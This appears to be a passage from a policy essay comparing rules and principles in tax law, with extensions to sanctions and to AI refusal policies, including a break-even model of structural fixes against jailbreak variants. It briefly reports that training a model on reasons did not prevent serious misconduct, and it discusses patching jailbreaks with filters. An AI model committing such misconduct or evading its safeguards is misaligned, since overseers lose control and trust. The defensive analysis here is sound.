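Kaplow separates this question from how detailed the law should be, because a rule can be a single number or a list of a thousand items. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), he adds that schemes for getting around simple tax laws may make complex ones unavoidable, and that complexity can sometimes reduce costs.

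Weisbach judges a line by how people will react to it. His measure is deadweight loss, what taxpayers lose beyond the money the government collects. For example, a 30% tax on wheat but not barley would raise $30 a year if people kept buying 100 bushels of wheat at a dollar each. If they cut back to 50 bushels and ate barley instead, the tax would raise only $15, but they would lose more than $15 because they prefer wheat.

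Weisbach's 1999 article recommends taxing each transaction like its closest substitute, just as a government that taxes butter might tax margarine too. But the tax should be lower if it would mostly drive people to a third product. The article's main example is the "check-the-box" rule that replaced the four-feature test for businesses. A business now generally counts as a partnership unless its shares trade publicly or it chooses to be a corporation. Companies that want public investors are unlikely to forgo them to save tax, so the new rule is harder to avoid than the old test.

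Even this line created a new loophole. Companies began setting up businesses that were corporations under foreign law and partnerships under American law, and by 1998 the Treasury was trying to stop them from using these hybrids to avoid tax on foreign income. Taxing all businesses alike would have been a more complete fix. But Weisbach (2000), in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*, assumes that policymakers can usually move the boundary between two categories but can't abolish the categories.

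In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the criminologist John Braithwaite argues that precision does not always bring certainty. On his account, precise rules give more consistent results when the conduct is simple, but principles do better as it becomes more complex. This is plausible for tax. There are hundreds of overlapping rules, so two competent advisers can reach opposite answers by combining them differently, and a client can pay for the answer that saves more money. A principle leaves more to judgement in each case, but it gives advisers fewer technicalities to combine.

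Braithwaite would make the principles binding and use detailed rules as examples of how they apply. Duff says in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* that this could help courts apply general anti-avoidance rules, which is notoriously hard in common-law countries with very detailed tax statutes. Duff also wants tax officials, advisers, judges and academics to talk to one another more, so that they understand the law in similar ways. Pinder, an official in the Australian Treasury, made a related case in *The coherent principles approach to tax law design*, arguing that tax law written around principles can be more certain, less complex and more flexible.

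Kaplow and Braithwaite disagree about whether rules or principles make the law easier to know in advance. Both could be right about different fields, since Kaplow describes the typical case and Braithwaite describes what happens as complexity grows. A tax office could test Braithwaite's claim by giving the same deals to two groups of officials, one with detailed rules and one with a principle, and comparing how often the members of each group agree.

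The conflict between Braithwaite and Weisbach is harder to resolve. A principle can settle a borderline case only if the law has a purpose that bears on it, and Weisbach thinks most of the difficult distinctions in tax law have no such purpose. For example, American law generally taxes the gain on an asset only when the owner sells it. The usual reasons are that the asset may be hard to value and the owner may not have the cash to pay the tax. Neither reason applies to shares traded on an exchange, so a court can't use them to decide whether hedging those shares should count as a sale. Weisbach would instead ask which answer better discourages wasteful tax planning.

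Principles suit sanctions and AI refusals better than they suit much of tax law. Reducing Russia's oil income and preventing serious harm are clear aims, even if people disagree about particular cargoes or requests. But a clear aim doesn't guarantee that the principle will be applied reliably. Anthropic found that training Claude on reasons improved its behaviour but didn't prevent serious misconduct.

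### A break-even comparison

Whether a structural rule is worth its cost depends partly on how many new variants the rule-maker would otherwise have to patch. Suppose evaders find v new variants a year. With a list, each variant does harm h before it is blocked and costs p to patch. A structural rule leaves a share r of both the harm and the patching, because a few evaders will get round it too. Each year the rule saves:

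v(h + p)(1 − r)

It pays when this is more than its own yearly cost, including enforcement and false positives.

With h = 50, p = 5 and r = 0.2, the rule saves 44 for each variant. At a yearly cost of 120, it is worthwhile if there are at least three new variants a year. These numbers are invented, but changing them one or two at a time shows what the result depends on.

| Situation | Saved per year | Yearly cost of the rule | Does it pay? |
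|---|---|---|---|
| Four variants a year | 176 | 120 | Yes |
| Two variants a year | 88 | 120 | No |
| Four variants, but half the harm and patching remains (r = 0.5) | 110 | 120 | No |
| Four variants, but fast patches cut the harm from each to 20 | 80 | 120 | No |
| Two variants, with exemptions that halve the rule's cost but raise r to 0.3 | 77 | 60 | Yes |

A defender who can patch quickly has less reason to adopt a burdensome structural rule. The case for lists is therefore stronger for AI refusals than for tax, at least for harm that takes weeks to carry out.

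Rare disasters, by contrast, strengthen the case for a structural fix. If one variant in a hundred does harm of 5,000 and the rest do 50, the average harm roughly doubles to 100. The rule then saves 168 a year with only two variants, which is enough to justify it. A developer worried about biological weapons might therefore adopt a structural fix after very few successful jailbreaks, or before the first.

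A rule also has to last long enough to make up for the work of adopting it. With four variants a year, the rule comes out ahead by 56 units a year. If designing and passing it takes 200 units, it needs more than three and a half years to break even, and suspending it sooner would leave a net loss.

v is the hardest number to estimate because it counts only future variants. A rule-maker who has blocked four schemes in a year may soon face four more, or may have blocked the last easy one. Frictions and the remaining supply of loopholes are better guides to this than the number of schemes already blocked.

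### Mixed designs

A rule-maker can combine different kinds of fix. The last row of the table shows a general rule with safe harbours, which are descriptions of conduct the rule leaves alone. This design fits when legitimate conduct is common, easy to recognise and hard for evaders to imitate. An exemption for land that a partnership has held for three years works reasonably well because a promoter can't create those years on paper, though a patient one can wait. An exemption for anyone who writes down a business purpose would be nearly useless, since planners already write memos stating one.

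In such a system, safe harbours can also become more lenient over time while the treatment of listed transactions gets tougher, an option Brennan and Schizer discuss. Officials could start with cautious exemptions and add more as they learn which deals are harmless. Anthropic did something similar when it narrowed Fable's biology filter.

Combining a general rule with a quickly updated list of known evasions makes sense when an evasion can spread faster than a court or a developer can apply the rule to it. A new tax shelter may reach thousands of investors before the first judgment. Listing it warns investors and shows auditors where to look, while the general rule covers versions that nobody has listed yet. Lawmakers have to specify that the list isn't exhaustive, or planners can argue that anything missing from it is allowed. AI developers can similarly block a reported jailbreak with a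 quick filter while they work on a fix for its whole class. Removing the filter once that fix works also ends the false positives the filter caused.

Some legitimate transactions are rare and valuable enough to judge individually in advance. According to *Walking a Fine Line*, tax authorities draw lines with general rule-making, decisions in individual cases, private letter rulings and licensing. In a private letter ruling, the authority tells one taxpayer in writing how it will tax a planned deal. This removes the uncertainty of a broad rule for people willing to disclose their plans, which evaders usually are not. Licences for chip exports and vetted access to AI models serve a similar purpose. Individual review causes delays, so it doesn't suit millions of ordinary AI requests a day.

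Choi proposes that agencies make open policy judgements when they issue guidance for the future, and that courts mostly stick to established doctrines when they judge completed deals. This division fits fields like tax, where new schemes keep appearing but people need to know what is allowed before they act. It has become harder to carry out in the United States because Choi relied partly on the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. Under that doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

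A list alone can still be enough if the evader's options are few and hard to replace. If only a dozen foreign refineries could process a country's oil, naming all twelve and enforcing the ban would close the market about as well as a general rule, and would avoid arguments over what such a rule meant.
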